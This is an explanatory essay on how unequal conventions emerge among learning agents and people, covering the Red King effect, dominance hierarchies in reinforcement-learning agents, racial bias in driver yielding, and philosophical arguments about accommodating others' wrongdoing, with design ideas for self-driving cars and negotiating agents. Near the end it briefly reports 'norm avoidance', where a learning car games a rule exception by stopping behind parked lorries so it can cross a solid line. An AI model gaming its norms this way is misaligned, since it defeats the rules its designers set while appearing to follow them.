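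Such classes may eventually give way to equal division, but this can take an enormously long time. According to a mathematical result that Axtell and colleagues report, the population will spend most of its time at or near equal division in the very long run if memories and populations are large enough and random choices rare enough. In the version without tags, however, ten agents who each remembered 13 opponents took more than 100,000 periods on average to escape from the fractious state, and agents who remembered 18 took about a million. Escapes from a class system were so rare, even with ten agents of each kind, that Axtell and colleagues didn't try to time them.

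Each agent bargains about once per period, so no person would live through a million periods. Software agents might get through that many in a day. But software can also remember far more than 18 encounters, and the waiting time grows exponentially with memory. The wait can be considerably shorter where agents mostly deal with their neighbours, because a small neighbourhood can switch to a new convention without waiting for everybody else.

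### Why the smaller group often does worse

With equal numbers of dark and light agents, either group could end up with the advantage. In *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, Bruner (2017) examined what happens when one group is smaller.

The idea comes from biology. According to the *Red Queen* hypothesis, species gain by evolving quickly. In 2003 Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann described a *Red King effect*, in which two species benefit each other and the one that evolves more slowly ends up with the larger share of the benefit. In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) compares this to winning a game of Chicken by throwing your steering wheel out of the window, so that the other driver, who can still adapt, is the one who swerves.

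Group size can produce the same difference in speed. If a minority makes up 20 percent of a population that mixes at random, 80 percent of its members' encounters are with the majority, while only 20 percent of the majority's encounters are with the minority. Minority members therefore have four times as much reason to learn how to deal with the other group.

In Bruner's simulations, agents demand 4, 5 or 6 units out of 10, and more successful strategies spread within each group. With groups of equal size, nearly 60 percent of runs ended in an equal split, and each group came out ahead in half of the rest. When the minority was 1 percent of the population, it got the smaller share in about 62 percent of runs and the larger share in fewer than 7 percent.

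Early on, when demands are still random, the lowest demand earns the most. If opponents ask for 4, 5 and 6 equally often, asking for 4 earns 4 on average, asking for 5 earns about 3.3, and asking for 6 earns 2. The minority quickly learns to ask for 4. By the time the majority has learned much about the minority, the minority is already asking for little, so the majority does best by demanding 6. This happens even though nobody in the model is prejudiced and the two groups have the same abilities and preferences.

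Minorities don't always face this disadvantage. O'Connor's agents learn from memory, like those of Axtell and colleagues. She found the effect when the low demand was 3 or more out of 10, but it weakly reversed when the low demand was 1 or 2. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, asking for 8 at the start earns about 2.7 on average and asking for 2 earns 2, so quick learners are more likely to learn to ask for 8 than for 2. Bruner found a stronger reversal in a game where two people want to meet but prefer different places. A minority of 5 percent got its preferred place in over 64 percent of runs.

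The effect also depends on how agents learn. It disappeared in Bruner's model when the same fraction of each group switched to its best response at every step, because both groups then adapted at the same speed. O'Connor's agents also choose best responses, but they learn only from their own encounters, so the minority builds up memories of the majority faster than vice versa.

Other changes made the minority's position worse. When agents were averse to risk, the Red King effect returned even with a low demand of 2, because they valued a certain small payoff more than a gamble on a large one. Norms that already favoured the majority had the same effect. O'Connor also varied how likely agents were to make the high demand the first time they met an outsider, using a minority of 10 percent and a low demand of 3. As this initial hostility rose, the share of runs in which the majority took the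 larger part rose from 20 percent to about 85 percent.

A small fleet of self-driving cars is in the minority's position. Nearly every driver it meets is human, while most human drivers seldom meet one of its cars, so the fleet learns faster than they do, especially if it pools its data. At the bridge, if SUVs push half the time, yielding earns −1 on average and pushing earns −2.5, so a quick learner would start by yielding. Human drivers would then gradually discover that pushing works. This fits online experiments in which people bullied cautious cars, but nobody has tested whether learning speed is the cause.

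People seem to drift in the direction the models predict. In *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019) recruited 112 people for 14 sessions of a bargaining game. Each session had a majority of six and a minority of two, and people played only against members of the other group. In each encounter, each person chose 4 or 6, and both got nothing if both chose 6. Nobody knew there were groups. The two minority members played all 100 rounds, while majority members played about 33 each.

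In the first 20 rounds, the two groups chose 4 almost equally often. In the last 20, the minority chose it 69 percent of the time and the majority 50 percent. The gap varied widely across sessions. In one session, the minority's rate of choosing 4 was 92 percentage points higher than the majority's, and in another it was 41 points lower. Mohseni and colleagues describe the result as suggestive because it was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the experiment was too small to detect such an effect reliably.

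The majority also had little to gain by demanding more. Against opponents who chose 4 in 69 percent of encounters, choosing 6 would have earned about 4.1 on average, barely more than the safe 4. A firm convention might have taken many more rounds to form, if it formed at all.

### Learning machines with a pecking order

The agents in those models follow simple formulas. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran a similar test with neural networks that learn by trial and error. They trained 300 separate populations of six agents to play Chicken, with the same payoffs as in the bridge table. Each round paired the agents at random, and each agent could see only its opponent's number.

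The agents formed rankings without being programmed to. In many pairs, one agent learned to push and the other to yield. Rachum and colleagues counted one agent as dominating another if it pushed more often by at least 55 percentage points. The 300 populations produced 248 distinct hierarchies. All but 17 of these were straight pecking orders. The 17 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

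Each agent's place in the hierarchy appears to be random. No hierarchy appeared in more than three populations. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways, and 300 random draws from those rankings would give roughly 240 different ones, close to what the experiment found.

Once a hierarchy forms, its members enforce it without meaning to. An agent that has learned to push against everyone below it will also push when one of them stops yielding. Both then lose 10, and the lower-ranked agent learns to yield again.

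To test whether this depends on knowing who the opponent is, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. They trained ten populations at each of 11 levels of noise, from always correct to always random. The more reliably agents could identify their opponents, the more strongly one member of each pair came to dominate. This is good evidence for the first link in the chain, at least in simulation. The Red King effect in Bruner's model also depends on recognition. With a minority of 25 percent, it held only if agents recognised each other's group more than 95 percent of the time. Anonymity may therefore protect weaker parties in an online market, but it is hardly possible on the road, where an SUV is easy to tell from a hatchback.

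The hierarchies could also persist after most of their members were replaced. Rachum and colleagues moved some trained agents into new populations, where the missing numbers went to untrained agents that had nothing else in common with the previous holders. With only two veterans present, the four newcomers typically reproduced 80 percent of the dominance relations among the previous holders of their numbers, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Both veterans yield to a newcomer with a high-ranking number and push when they meet one with a low-ranking number. The newcomers probably carry the habits they learn this way into their encounters with one another.

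The set-up makes this inheritance easier than it would be in many real groups. Rachum and colleagues describe training only the newcomers, so a veteran won't change its behavior however long a newcomer refuses to defer. Early tests with faster learning also produced less stable hierarchies, in which agents seemed to settle into a rank but later moved to another.

### What a pecking order is good for

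Even unequal deference has benefits. In many animal species, a settled ranking stops conflicts over food or mates from escalating into injury. Rachum and colleagues want designers to use dominance hierarchies to help groups of AI agents coordinate.

The bridge payoffs show how large the benefit can be. Suppose six agents meet one another equally often. They could have a fixed ranking, take turns at going first, or have no settled order, with each pushing at random 5/13 of the time. These are the average payoffs per encounter:

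| Position in the ranking | Fixed ranking | Taking turns | No settled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5.0 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| 2nd | 3.6 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| 3rd | 2.2 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| 4th | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| 5th | −0.6 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| 6th | −2.0 | 1.5 | −0.8 |

The fixed ranking leaves every agent except the lowest better off than constant conflict would. Even the fifth agent, which yields to four of the other five, gains slightly. Breaking up the hierarchy without replacing it would therefore hurt most of the agents the change was meant to help.

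But taking turns prevents just as many collisions and produces the same total, and it leaves the lower half of the ranking better off. Rachum and colleagues' agents couldn't learn to take turns because they couldn't see whose turn it was, whereas drivers at a bridge can see a give-way sign. The case for hierarchy is therefore strongest where no fairer rule is available.

Defenders of learned conventions can also point out that an arbitrary ranking needn't favour those who are already powerful, but this holds only among equals. In the 300 populations, every agent stood to lose the same amount in a crash, and high rank was a matter of luck. An agent that loses less in a crash has a higher threshold for yielding, so if one of the six were an SUV, it would probably reach the top more often. In O'Connor's results on existing norms, groups that started with an advantage were also more likely to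 keep it in a new setting.

### Drivers and Black pedestrians

Several field studies have tested whether American drivers yield less readily to Black pedestrians. If they do, software trained on recordings of those drivers might learn to do the same.

In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014) had three Black men and three White men take turns waiting at a marked crossing in Portland, Oregon. All six were in their twenties, had a similar build and wore the same clothes. On average, 2.02 cars passed the Black men before one stopped, and they waited 9.79 seconds, compared with 0.98 cars and 7.40 seconds for the White men. State law required drivers to stop only once a pedestrian had stepped into the road. The men stayed on the kerb, so the study measured drivers' courtesy rather than their compliance with the law.

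The first car to arrive stopped for 56 percent of the White men and 49 percent of the Black men, which isn't a significant difference. But when the first car didn't stop, the next one also passed White men about half the time and Black men almost nine times in ten. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers may have copied the car ahead. If so, the chain of learned deference would have taken place within a few seconds, but the comparison rests on only about 20 crossings in each group.

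A larger follow-up, *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Kahn, McMahon and colleagues, 2017), compared how drivers treated Black and White men and women at another Portland crossing, before and after the city marked it with stripes and signs. Before the markings, drivers hardly stopped for anyone. Afterwards, the first car stopped for 59 percent of White pedestrians and 49 percent of Black ones. Drivers who stopped tended to stop closer to Black pedestrians. But there was no significant racial difference in waiting time or in how many cars passed, the two measures that had differed in the first study.

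The new markings affected drivers' behaviour far more than the pedestrian's race did. A car stopped in 19 percent of trials before the city added them and in 97 percent afterwards. A clear rule can evidently change a habit quickly, but the racial gap in whether the first car stopped appeared only after drivers had begun to stop.

Evidence from other cities is mixed. *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes*, a Las Vegas study published in 2016, compared drivers' behaviour towards one Black woman and one White woman. In a high-income neighbourhood, more cars drove through the crossing when the Black woman was already in the road than when the White woman was. With only one woman in each group, the study can't separate the effect of race from other differences between them.

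Haddad, Podnar and colleagues analysed over 1,000 hours of video from two junctions in Austin, Texas, for *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*. In 3,124 encounters between vehicles and pedestrians, drivers yielded less often when the pedestrian was Black or Brown, male or older. The strongest predictor of whether a driver yielded was whether the pedestrian was breaking the crossing rules. The statistical model accounted for this, but the study was observational, so the groups of pedestrians may have differed in other ways that the video didn't capture.

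Given these studies, some drivers in some places probably yield less to Black pedestrians. Their results conflict on when the difference appears, and the experiments used few pedestrians, so it isn't safe to apply any of their figures to a whole country's recorded traffic.

### Would a self-driving car learn the same habit?

Nobody appears to have shown that a driving system has inherited this pattern. All of these studies observed human drivers.

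Whether a system could inherit it depends on its training data. A model that learns to drive from camera images has direct information about skin colour, while one trained only on maps and positions, like those in Waymo's public dataset, does not. Even with camera images, a fixed rule to stop for anyone waiting at a crossing would break the third link, since the car would stop whatever the forecast was.

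Position data could still reflect the habit indirectly. People whom drivers often pass may learn to stand back from the kerb until the road is clear. A model might then learn, correctly, that pedestrians who stand back usually wait. The car goes ahead, the person waits, and the recording confirms the forecast. Removing race from the data wouldn't stop this loop, because the model can make the forecast without knowing the pedestrian's race. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by repeating the Portland experiment with driverless cars, varying both who waits at the kerb and how far back they stand.

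The effects across a whole society are harder to predict. The simulated populations had no police, no courts and no customers who could complain, and their agents cared only about payoffs. A robotaxi company can also change how its entire fleet drives overnight, which no group of human drivers can do. That could end an unfair convention far sooner than the models suggest. But thousands of cars with the same software act on the same forecast, so one mistaken estimate could affect every bridge in a city at once. If their planners schedule the most aggressive driver to go first, the cars would yield by design.

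No study has followed a deployed system through all four links. Waymo could test part of the chain by checking its recordings to see whether human drivers cut in less often after its cars became more assertive in 2025.

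## Is it right to plan around other people's expected wrongdoing?

Yielding to a pushy driver may encourage the next one, but it avoids a crash today. The argument for giving way at the bridge has four steps:

1. An agent ought to do whatever will turn out best, given what others will do.
2. The SUV driver will wrongly push onto the bridge, whatever the hatchback does.
3. If the SUV pushes, yielding turns out better than pushing.
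4. So the hatchback ought to yield.

This *accommodation argument* is valid, and step 3 is hard to dispute when the alternative is a collision. But the same reasoning can imply that a woman should ask for a lower salary because employers penalise women who ask for more, or that a tenant should keep quiet about a broken boiler because the landlord evicts people who complain. Those conclusions are less comfortable, which is a reason to examine steps 1 and 2 more closely.

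### When the expected wrongdoer is oneself

Philosophers have tested the idea behind step 1 mostly using cases about people who expect to behave badly themselves. Suppose a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never writes them, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate is able to write the comments, but she won't write them if she agrees to.

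*Actualism* is the view that what she ought to do now depends on what she would actually do later, so she ought to decline. *Possibilism* is the view that it depends on the best she could do later, so she ought to agree. Holly Smith devised the original case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used a version of it to defend actualism in 1986.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains that both views have implications that are hard to accept. If the student would commit suicide after getting no offers, possibilists still have to hold that Procrastinate ought to agree. They reply that Procrastinate also has a conditional obligation to decline if she isn't going to write the comments. If a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualists have to hold that he ought to kill one today, even though he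 could kill nobody on either day. This seems to let him off far too easily.

In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter accept that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that she ought to say yes and then write the comments. Although she can't do both, she can still do everything she ought to, because if she said yes and wrote the comments, the reason for saying no, that she wouldn't write them, would no longer hold.

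Hieronymi (2026) argues in *Prediction and Decision* that planning around one's own predicted failings can be responsible. Procrastinate should look for a way to get herself to write the comments, such as a bet she would hate to lose, and decline if she can't find one. But it matters what she hopes to gain. Hieronymi discusses the philosopher Stephen White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre reasons that since he will eventually reveal a friend's secret, he may as well do it now and impress the popular crowd. White objects that Pierre is using his own disloyalty to get a benefit that a loyal friend would have to give up. White is more forgiving if Pierre tells the secret now only because he would otherwise tell it later, when it would harm his friend much more.

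### When it is someone else

The dispute mostly doesn't affect step 1 in the bridge case, because the wrongdoer there is another person. Woodard points out in *What's wrong with possibilism* that actualists and possibilists both take other people's actual responses as given. Possibilists make an exception only for the agent's own responses. That exception makes sense because Procrastinate can write the comments, but the hatchback can't operate the SUV's brakes.

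The SUV driver can press it, so the driver is in Procrastinate's position and can't excuse speeding up by saying, "I'm going to push anyway, so I may as well get there first." A manufacturer can't use a forecast of its own cars' behavior as an excuse either, because it can reprogram them.

Some moral theories do idealise other people. Rule consequentialists hold that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if generally accepted, even when dealing with someone who won't follow them. But Woodard notes that all the leading versions allow exceptions when following the rule would lead to disaster, and a head-on collision would surely count as one.

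Woodard recommends a more moderate view to people drawn to possibilism. On this view, an act's effects always matter, but there may also be a reason to do something because it is part of the best available pattern of action. He leaves open whether such a pattern can include other people's acts. If it can, the hatchback has some reason to go when the sign gives it priority, because that is its part in a pattern where everyone obeys the sign. The danger of killing someone easily outweighs this reason. In a price negotiation, where the worst outcome may be a lost sale, the same kind of reason could justify holding out for a fair price.

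White's objection to Pierre also seems to apply here. Suppose an adviser expects employers to penalise a woman who asks for $120,000, and suggests $110,000 to protect her. Meanwhile, an employer offers her less than it would offer a man, because it expects its rivals to do the same. Both are planning around other people's bias, but the adviser is trying to limit its harm to her, while the employer is profiting from it.

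### Other people's failures and one's own fair share

Even if an agent should take other people's wrongdoing as given, it may not have to make up for all of it. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy argued that when some people don't do their fair share to help others, the rest don't have to do more than their own. Suppose severe poverty would end if every well-off person gave 5 percent of their income, but half of them give nothing. On Murphy's view, the other half still have to give only 5 percent.

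The usual objection to the view that people need only do their own share is that it sounds monstrous in an emergency. Two children are drowning in a pond, and two adults are close enough to save one each. One adult walks away. The other saves a child and could easily save the second, but has already done what would have been enough if both had helped. Hardly anyone would accept that as a reason to let the second child drown.

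Murphy's view is more persuasive about sacrifices that go on for years than about a single rescue, and waiting at a bridge is more like the ongoing sacrifice. Suppose hatchbacks and SUVs meet 100 times and each has priority half the time, so a fair share is 50 waits each. If the SUV drivers never wait, the hatchbacks wait 100 times, and their passengers have a legitimate complaint about the extra 50. But the complaint doesn't entitle a hatchback to push ahead, because Murphy's limit applies to the duty to help people, and a driver who avoids a collision is mainly refraining from harming them.

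### The kidnapper's argument

According to step 2, the SUV driver will push *no matter what the hatchback does*. That may be true of one driver two seconds from the bridge, but it is often false of drivers in general, since people in the online bridge game bullied a car less once it had punished them for it. A manufacturer choosing how its whole fleet will drive therefore can't treat other drivers' behaviour as fixed.

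Even when a prediction of wrongdoing is true, it matters who relies on it. G. A. Cohen's *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991) gives the example of an argument about a kidnapping: children should be with their parents; this kidnapper will return the child only if the parents pay; so the parents should pay. A friend of the family could offer this argument in good faith. The argument is just as sound if the kidnapper offers it, but he disgraces himself by doing so, because he is the one who makes the second premise true and he could make it false by letting the child go.

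Cohen turned this into a test for public policies. An argument for a policy passes only if the people it mentions could present it to one another and justify the behaviour it attributes to them. He applied the test to the British government's 1988 cut in the top tax rate from 60 to 40 percent. Defenders of such cuts argued that talented people would work harder and the poor would benefit. Cohen thought that a talented rich person who said this to a poor one would struggle to explain why they would work less hard at 60 percent. He didn't claim that the rich are as bad as kidnappers, and he set aside replies that appeal to what the rich deserve or are entitled to.

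*Incentives, Offers, and Community* (2017) replies that people may receive higher pay because someone offered it, not because they demanded it, and that such offers suit a society that cooperates for mutual advantage. This is a useful correction, because having a strong bargaining position isn't always like holding a hostage. Even if two sellers have equally strong positions, one who turns down 35 because another buyer has offered 40 can explain the refusal to anyone, while one who frightened off competing sellers can't.

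GamePlan, which schedules the most aggressive driver to go first, also does badly on Cohen's test. An aggressive driver would have to tell the others, "I should go first because I'd go first anyway." A public rule about who goes first implies that whoever goes first has something like a right to. A single car can brake to avoid a crash without implying that the other driver had a right to go, so it doesn't have this problem.

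The parents may still be right to pay. Cohen notes that paying may encourage more kidnapping and means giving in to a vile threat, but he thinks it is often justified because so much is at stake. A grandparent or an insurer who has the money may have the same reason to pay. They didn't create the kidnapper's intention and can't change it, and paying brings the child home. But their reason to pay doesn't give the kidnapper a claim to the money, so nobody owes him anything if the police free the child before the handover.

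Cohen would say that the payment is justified but not *comprehensively* justified, because it depends on unjustified behaviour. He says the same of policies for punishing crime, and accepts that they may still be good policies. The hatchback's braking is another example. It can be the right thing to do even though the driver who made it necessary has no right to expect it.

### Managing people and holding them to account

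Cohen compares people who refuse to justify their behaviour to people asking others to treat them like Martians, whose aggression one predicts and prepares for without expecting a discussion. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) calls this way of treating people the *objective attitude*, which sees another person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". The alternative is the *participant attitude*, in which people expect some goodwill from one another, resent its absence, and feel grateful when someone does more than they had to.

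The objective attitude is sometimes appropriate. Open University teaching material gives a child and an addict as examples of people Strawson thought we don't hold fully responsible. The law's principle of trust makes a similar exception for children. Extending that exception to everyone would be safer in one respect, but rather insulting to competent adults.

Marušić and White (2018) argue in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* that you can predict what someone will do without either believing or distrusting them. If your partner has betrayed your trust, is sorry, and tells you it won't happen again, you could believe them or distrust them. If you instead consider what kind of person they are and estimate a 60 percent chance that they will keep their word, then on their view you are doing neither, because you are relying only on the evidence.

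They see a similar failure in the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge finds her missing fiancé's ring in Ripley's room and shows it to the fiancé's father, who dismisses her suspicion as "female intuition". He explains why she believes it instead of considering whether she is right. A negotiating agent could make the same mistake. If a supplier says it can't deliver before March because a part is out of stock, an agent that only predicts will use the statement to estimate how low the supplier's price might go. It may never consider whether the shortage is a good reason to accept a later date.

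In *Against Strawsonian Epistemology*, Kornblith thinks this contrast is a false choice. When his wife says she will be late for dinner, he believes her because decades of evidence show that she is truthful. He doesn't rehearse the evidence, and relying on it doesn't mean treating her as an object. He also discounts a friend's praise of the friend's own children, since the friend has a blind spot about them, and the two men still get along fine.

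Kornblith seems right that forecasting someone's behaviour is compatible with respecting them, and it is also compatible with blaming them. If a colleague has been late for nine of the last ten meetings, you can schedule the important item for half an hour in and still ask for an explanation when they arrive twenty minutes late. Hieronymi makes a related point about one's own choices. People who are certain that they will marry their partner still have to decide to do it, because "Will I?" and "Shall I?" are different questions, answered by different kinds of reasons. Similarly, whether the SUV will stop is a different question from whether it should have stopped.

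If the SUV pushes through as expected, an agent that only forecasts behavior learns only that its prediction was correct. It has no grounds to complain, claim compensation or report the driver to the police, because these require a standard that the driver has broken and a person who can be held responsible.

### Why an officer's signal differs from a threat

The hatchback can also be right to stop for someone who has done nothing wrong, such as a police officer directing traffic. Joseph Raz's account of authority explains why this isn't just another case of giving in to power. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that authority normally serves the people under it. One person has legitimate authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by obeying than by relying on their own judgement.

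An officer at a junction can see both roads and stop one stream of cars while the other moves. Drivers already have reasons to get through safely and without long delays, and they will do better on both counts by following the officer's signals than by each working it out alone. The SUV driver at the bridge creates a new reason to stop by making it dangerous to go, but doesn't help the hatchback's driver act on any existing reason for crossing or waiting. The new reason disappears if the hatchback can safely clear the bridge first.

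On Raz's account, authority can be limited to particular people and subjects. A police officer who directs traffic well has no authority over how drivers vote. A bystander who starts directing cars around a crash might have some authority for as long as following the signals gets everyone through more safely. A job title can be evidence of authority, but it doesn't create authority by itself.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that people don't gain a right to demand your obedience just because you would do better by following their advice. A financial expert might manage your savings far better than you do, but you don't owe the expert an apology for ignoring their advice. This is a serious problem for Raz's account as a complete theory. It matters less for telling officers from bullies like the SUV driver, who has neither superior judgement nor a right to give orders.

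### Three hard cases

Suppose the SUV is speeding towards the bridge with a child in the back. If the driver is just reckless, holding firm to teach them a lesson would endanger a child who is as innocent as anyone in the hatchback. But the driver may be a parent rushing the child to a hospital with a severe allergic reaction, and would then have a good answer to Cohen's question. The hatchback can't tell which it is, but it should yield in both cases. The driver's reason matters afterwards, because a reckless driver deserves a fine and a parent rushing to a hospital may not.

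Milder resistance is harder to judge. The punishing car in the bridge game held people up for about 18 seconds, which would be a fair penalty for many bullies but could be terrible for a child in the car who can't breathe. If one pushy driver in a thousand had such an emergency, a fleet that blocked 100,000 pushy drivers a year would delay about 100 emergencies. Fines avoid this problem because they come after the driver has had a chance to explain.

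A threat backed by force raises a different problem, which Cohen illustrated with a conflict under way as he lectured. Soviet generals could tell Lithuania's leaders that bloodshed is terrible and that the army will intervene if Lithuania keeps pursuing independence, so Lithuania should stop. The Lithuanians could reply that bloodshed is terrible and that they will keep pursuing independence even if the army intervenes, so the army should stay out. Each side treats its own intention as a fact that the other has to work around. The accommodation argument supports both conclusions equally well, so it can't settle who ought to back down, which depends on whose intention is justified.

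Resistance can be just and still be unwise, since the stronger side may carry out its threat. It also matters who bears the risk. People can choose to endanger themselves for their country's independence, and many Lithuanians did. An agent that bargains or drives for someone else has much less right to put that person at risk by resisting, unless they have agreed to it. A tenant might decide to fight an unjust eviction, but software that fought it without asking her could leave her homeless for a principle she might not have chosen to defend.

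People sometimes disagree about what counts as wrongdoing. When a lane closes ahead, some drivers move over early and see those who drive to the end as queue-jumpers. Others think drivers should use both lanes until the end and then take turns, as German law requires. Each kind of driver can predict the other's behaviour perfectly and still consider it unfair. If both refuse to give way to what they see as cheating, they will block the road.

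Giving way has less of a downside here, and it isn't necessarily surrendering to a bully, because the other driver may have a reasonable case. An agent that is confident in its forecast should be less confident that the other party is to blame. Cohen's question is useful in this case because both drivers might have an answer to it. A negotiator can ask it directly, but a driver at the end of a lane usually has to settle for letting one car in and then going next.

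## How can one agent use both kinds of model?

A hatchback can brake for a speeding SUV, judge that the SUV should have stopped, and still try to change how SUVs treat hatchbacks next year. These jobs need different information, so a sensible design gives each its own part of the software:

1. A forecast of what the other party is about to do, which the agent uses to avoid harm now.
2. A normative standard, such as the road code, which it uses to judge what the other party did.
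3. A concession policy, which sets how much to give up over many encounters and how to respond to people who keep taking more than their share.

Suppose the forecast gives a 90 percent chance that the SUV will push ahead, so the car brakes. The SUV passes the give-way sign without stopping. Its driver has broken the road code, so the car saves the video. The company then uses its concession policy to decide whether to send the video to the police, ask the council for a camera, or drop the matter.

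If an agent keeps its forecast of what others will do separate from its standard for what they ought to do, each is less likely to distort the other. Aligned language models' forecasts seem to lean towards how people ought to behave, and a standard learned from traffic recordings would start to allow drivers to force their way in once enough of them did it. Separating the two also lets engineers check the forecast against what drivers did and the standard against the law.

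The same design would improve salary advice. In the earlier example, a chatbot could tell a woman that the employers' bias is unfair and that asking for as much as a man would cost her about $1,500 on average. She might well decide to ask for that much anyway.

Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, give a compact way to combine rules with goals. In situation s, the agent picks the action a that

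maximises v(s, a), subject to (s, a) being in the acceptable region

where v measures how far an action promotes some value, and the acceptable region contains everything the rules allow. A forecast can affect v, but saving a lot of time can't make it acceptable to run a red light. Sometimes the rules leave no acceptable action, as when a car can avoid a fallen cyclist only by crossing a solid line. Sileno and Zurek would rank the rules, and generally ask a person if the ranking doesn't settle the conflict. A moving car has no time to ask, so its makers have to do the ranking beforehand.

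Alcaraz's (2026) thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, combines a program that learns a task by trial and error with a judge that weighs stakeholders' arguments about whether a norm applies. Alcaraz warns of *norm avoidance*, in which the program may learn to game the norms. For example, a car that is allowed to cross a solid line whenever its lane is blocked might learn to pull up behind parked lorries so that it can cross.

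### What one refusal is worth

To set its concession policy, the agent has to estimate when holding out is worthwhile. In the Chicken table, a hatchback that always yields to an SUV that always pushes gets −2 a round. If it refuses once, they crash and it gets −10, which is 8 worse. Suppose the two take turns from then on. Each time the SUV yields, the hatchback gets 5 instead of −2, a gain of 7, so the SUV has to yield twice to make up the loss. A refusal that is certain to work therefore leaves the hatchback better off after three further rounds, or four if the SUV gets the first turn.

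Few refusals are certain to work. If q is the chance that a refusal changes the SUV's behaviour, and N is the number of further rounds, refusing is worthwhile on average when

q × 3.5 × N > extra loss from refusing

This gives the following numbers of further rounds:

| Chance that the refusal works | Refusing loses 1 more than yielding | Refusing loses 8 more | Refusing loses 998 more |
|---|---|---|---|
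| 100% | 1 | 3 | 286 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 571 |
| 10% | 3 | 23 | 2,852 |

For a refusal to be worthwhile, the two also have to meet again. If each round has a 50% chance of being their last, they can expect only one more round, and even a refusal that is certain to work loses 4.5 on average. A robotaxi will probably never encounter this driver again, so a refusal could be worthwhile only through its effect on the fleet's reputation.

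The last column shows what happens if a crash scores −1,000, which still understates how bad a death is. Even if a fleet had enough encounters to make the total positive, I don't think that would justify a collision. The people injured wouldn't be the ones who later crossed the bridge sooner, and they never agreed to the trade. On a road, the car must therefore refuse in a way it can safely call off, such as sounding the horn or holding its position at the line instead of reversing to make room. The punishing car in the online bridge game only blocked people for a while. A milder refusal is also more likely to be worthwhile. If it loses only 1 point more than yielding, a one in ten chance of success is enough to make up the loss within three rounds.

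In a negotiation, refusing usually means walking away, and an agent is freer to do that if the person it represents can manage without the deal.

### Learning rules by watching

Engineers can copy the road code into a car's software, but nobody has written down most of the norms that people live by. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that work out norms from other agents' behaviour. Each agent assumes that the others are pursuing their own interests within a shared set of rules. When one of them passes up an easy gain, a rule against taking it becomes more likely:

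new probability of the rule ∝ probability of the action if the rule holds × old probability of the rule

Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rule forbids picking apples on someone else's land. It then sees an agent walk past a neighbour's apples. Agents would do this 95 percent of the time if the rule existed and 20 percent of the time if it didn't, so the newcomer's estimate rises to 20 percent. After four such observations in total, it reaches 96 percent. If the newcomer then sees one agent take an apple, the estimate falls to about 63 percent.

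Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their method in a simulated world with apple orchards and a river that gradually gets polluted, which slows the apples' growth. Three experienced agents followed five norms. One forbade picking apples in another agent's territory, another required the cleaner to clean the river when more than 30 percent of it was dirty, and a third required the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples. A fourth agent didn't know which norms the others followed. It began by considering each of 68 possible norms unlikely and had 300 steps to observe the others. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran each condition 13 times and counted a norm as learned once the fourth agent thought it at least 95 percent likely.

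By the end, the newcomer had learned 83 percent of the real norms on average, or roughly four out of five, far faster than methods that need millions of steps of trial and error. But only 32 percent of the norms it had learned were real, because it had also learned about nine that nobody was following.

The newcomer inferred some of the false norms because they overlapped with real ones and the method assessed each rule separately. For example, a river that is more than 40 percent dirty is also more than 30 percent dirty. Other false norms reflected what happened to occur in the environment. The newcomer never saw anyone move when the river was more than 55 percent dirty, because the cleaner kept it from getting that dirty, and so it inferred that moving was forbidden above that level. It also underestimated a real norm, giving the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner a probability of only 40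 percent. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around to hand over the apples and often failed, which the newcomer took as evidence against the duty.

Either mistake could matter at the bridge. If hatchback drivers always brake because they fear a crash, a learner that underestimates the fear might conclude that a rule requires them to give way to SUVs. And if SUV drivers often ignore the sign, the learner might conclude that the sign doesn't require them to stop.

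### Learning from disapproval

People's reactions can help distinguish fear from obligation. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses honking as an example of a *sanction*, a response that shows approval or disapproval. Most drivers dislike being honked at because they know it signals disapproval. A shared database of honks could let cars learn the customs of each city. If bystanders honk at SUVs that barge onto the bridge, the hatchbacks in the braking data are probably yielding out of fear.

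In Vinitsky and colleagues' simulations, each agent used a public record of past punishments to train a classifier that predicted which behaviour the group would punish. The agent received a small bonus for punishing behaviour the classifier marked as disapproved, and a penalty for punishing anything else. In one game, berries grew faster when most were the same colour, but half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green. Groups with the classifier were better at settling on one colour and earned more overall, even after subtracting the harm from punishments.

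Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish those who don't, the classifier learns to approve of planting blue, and the punishments then keep everyone doing it.

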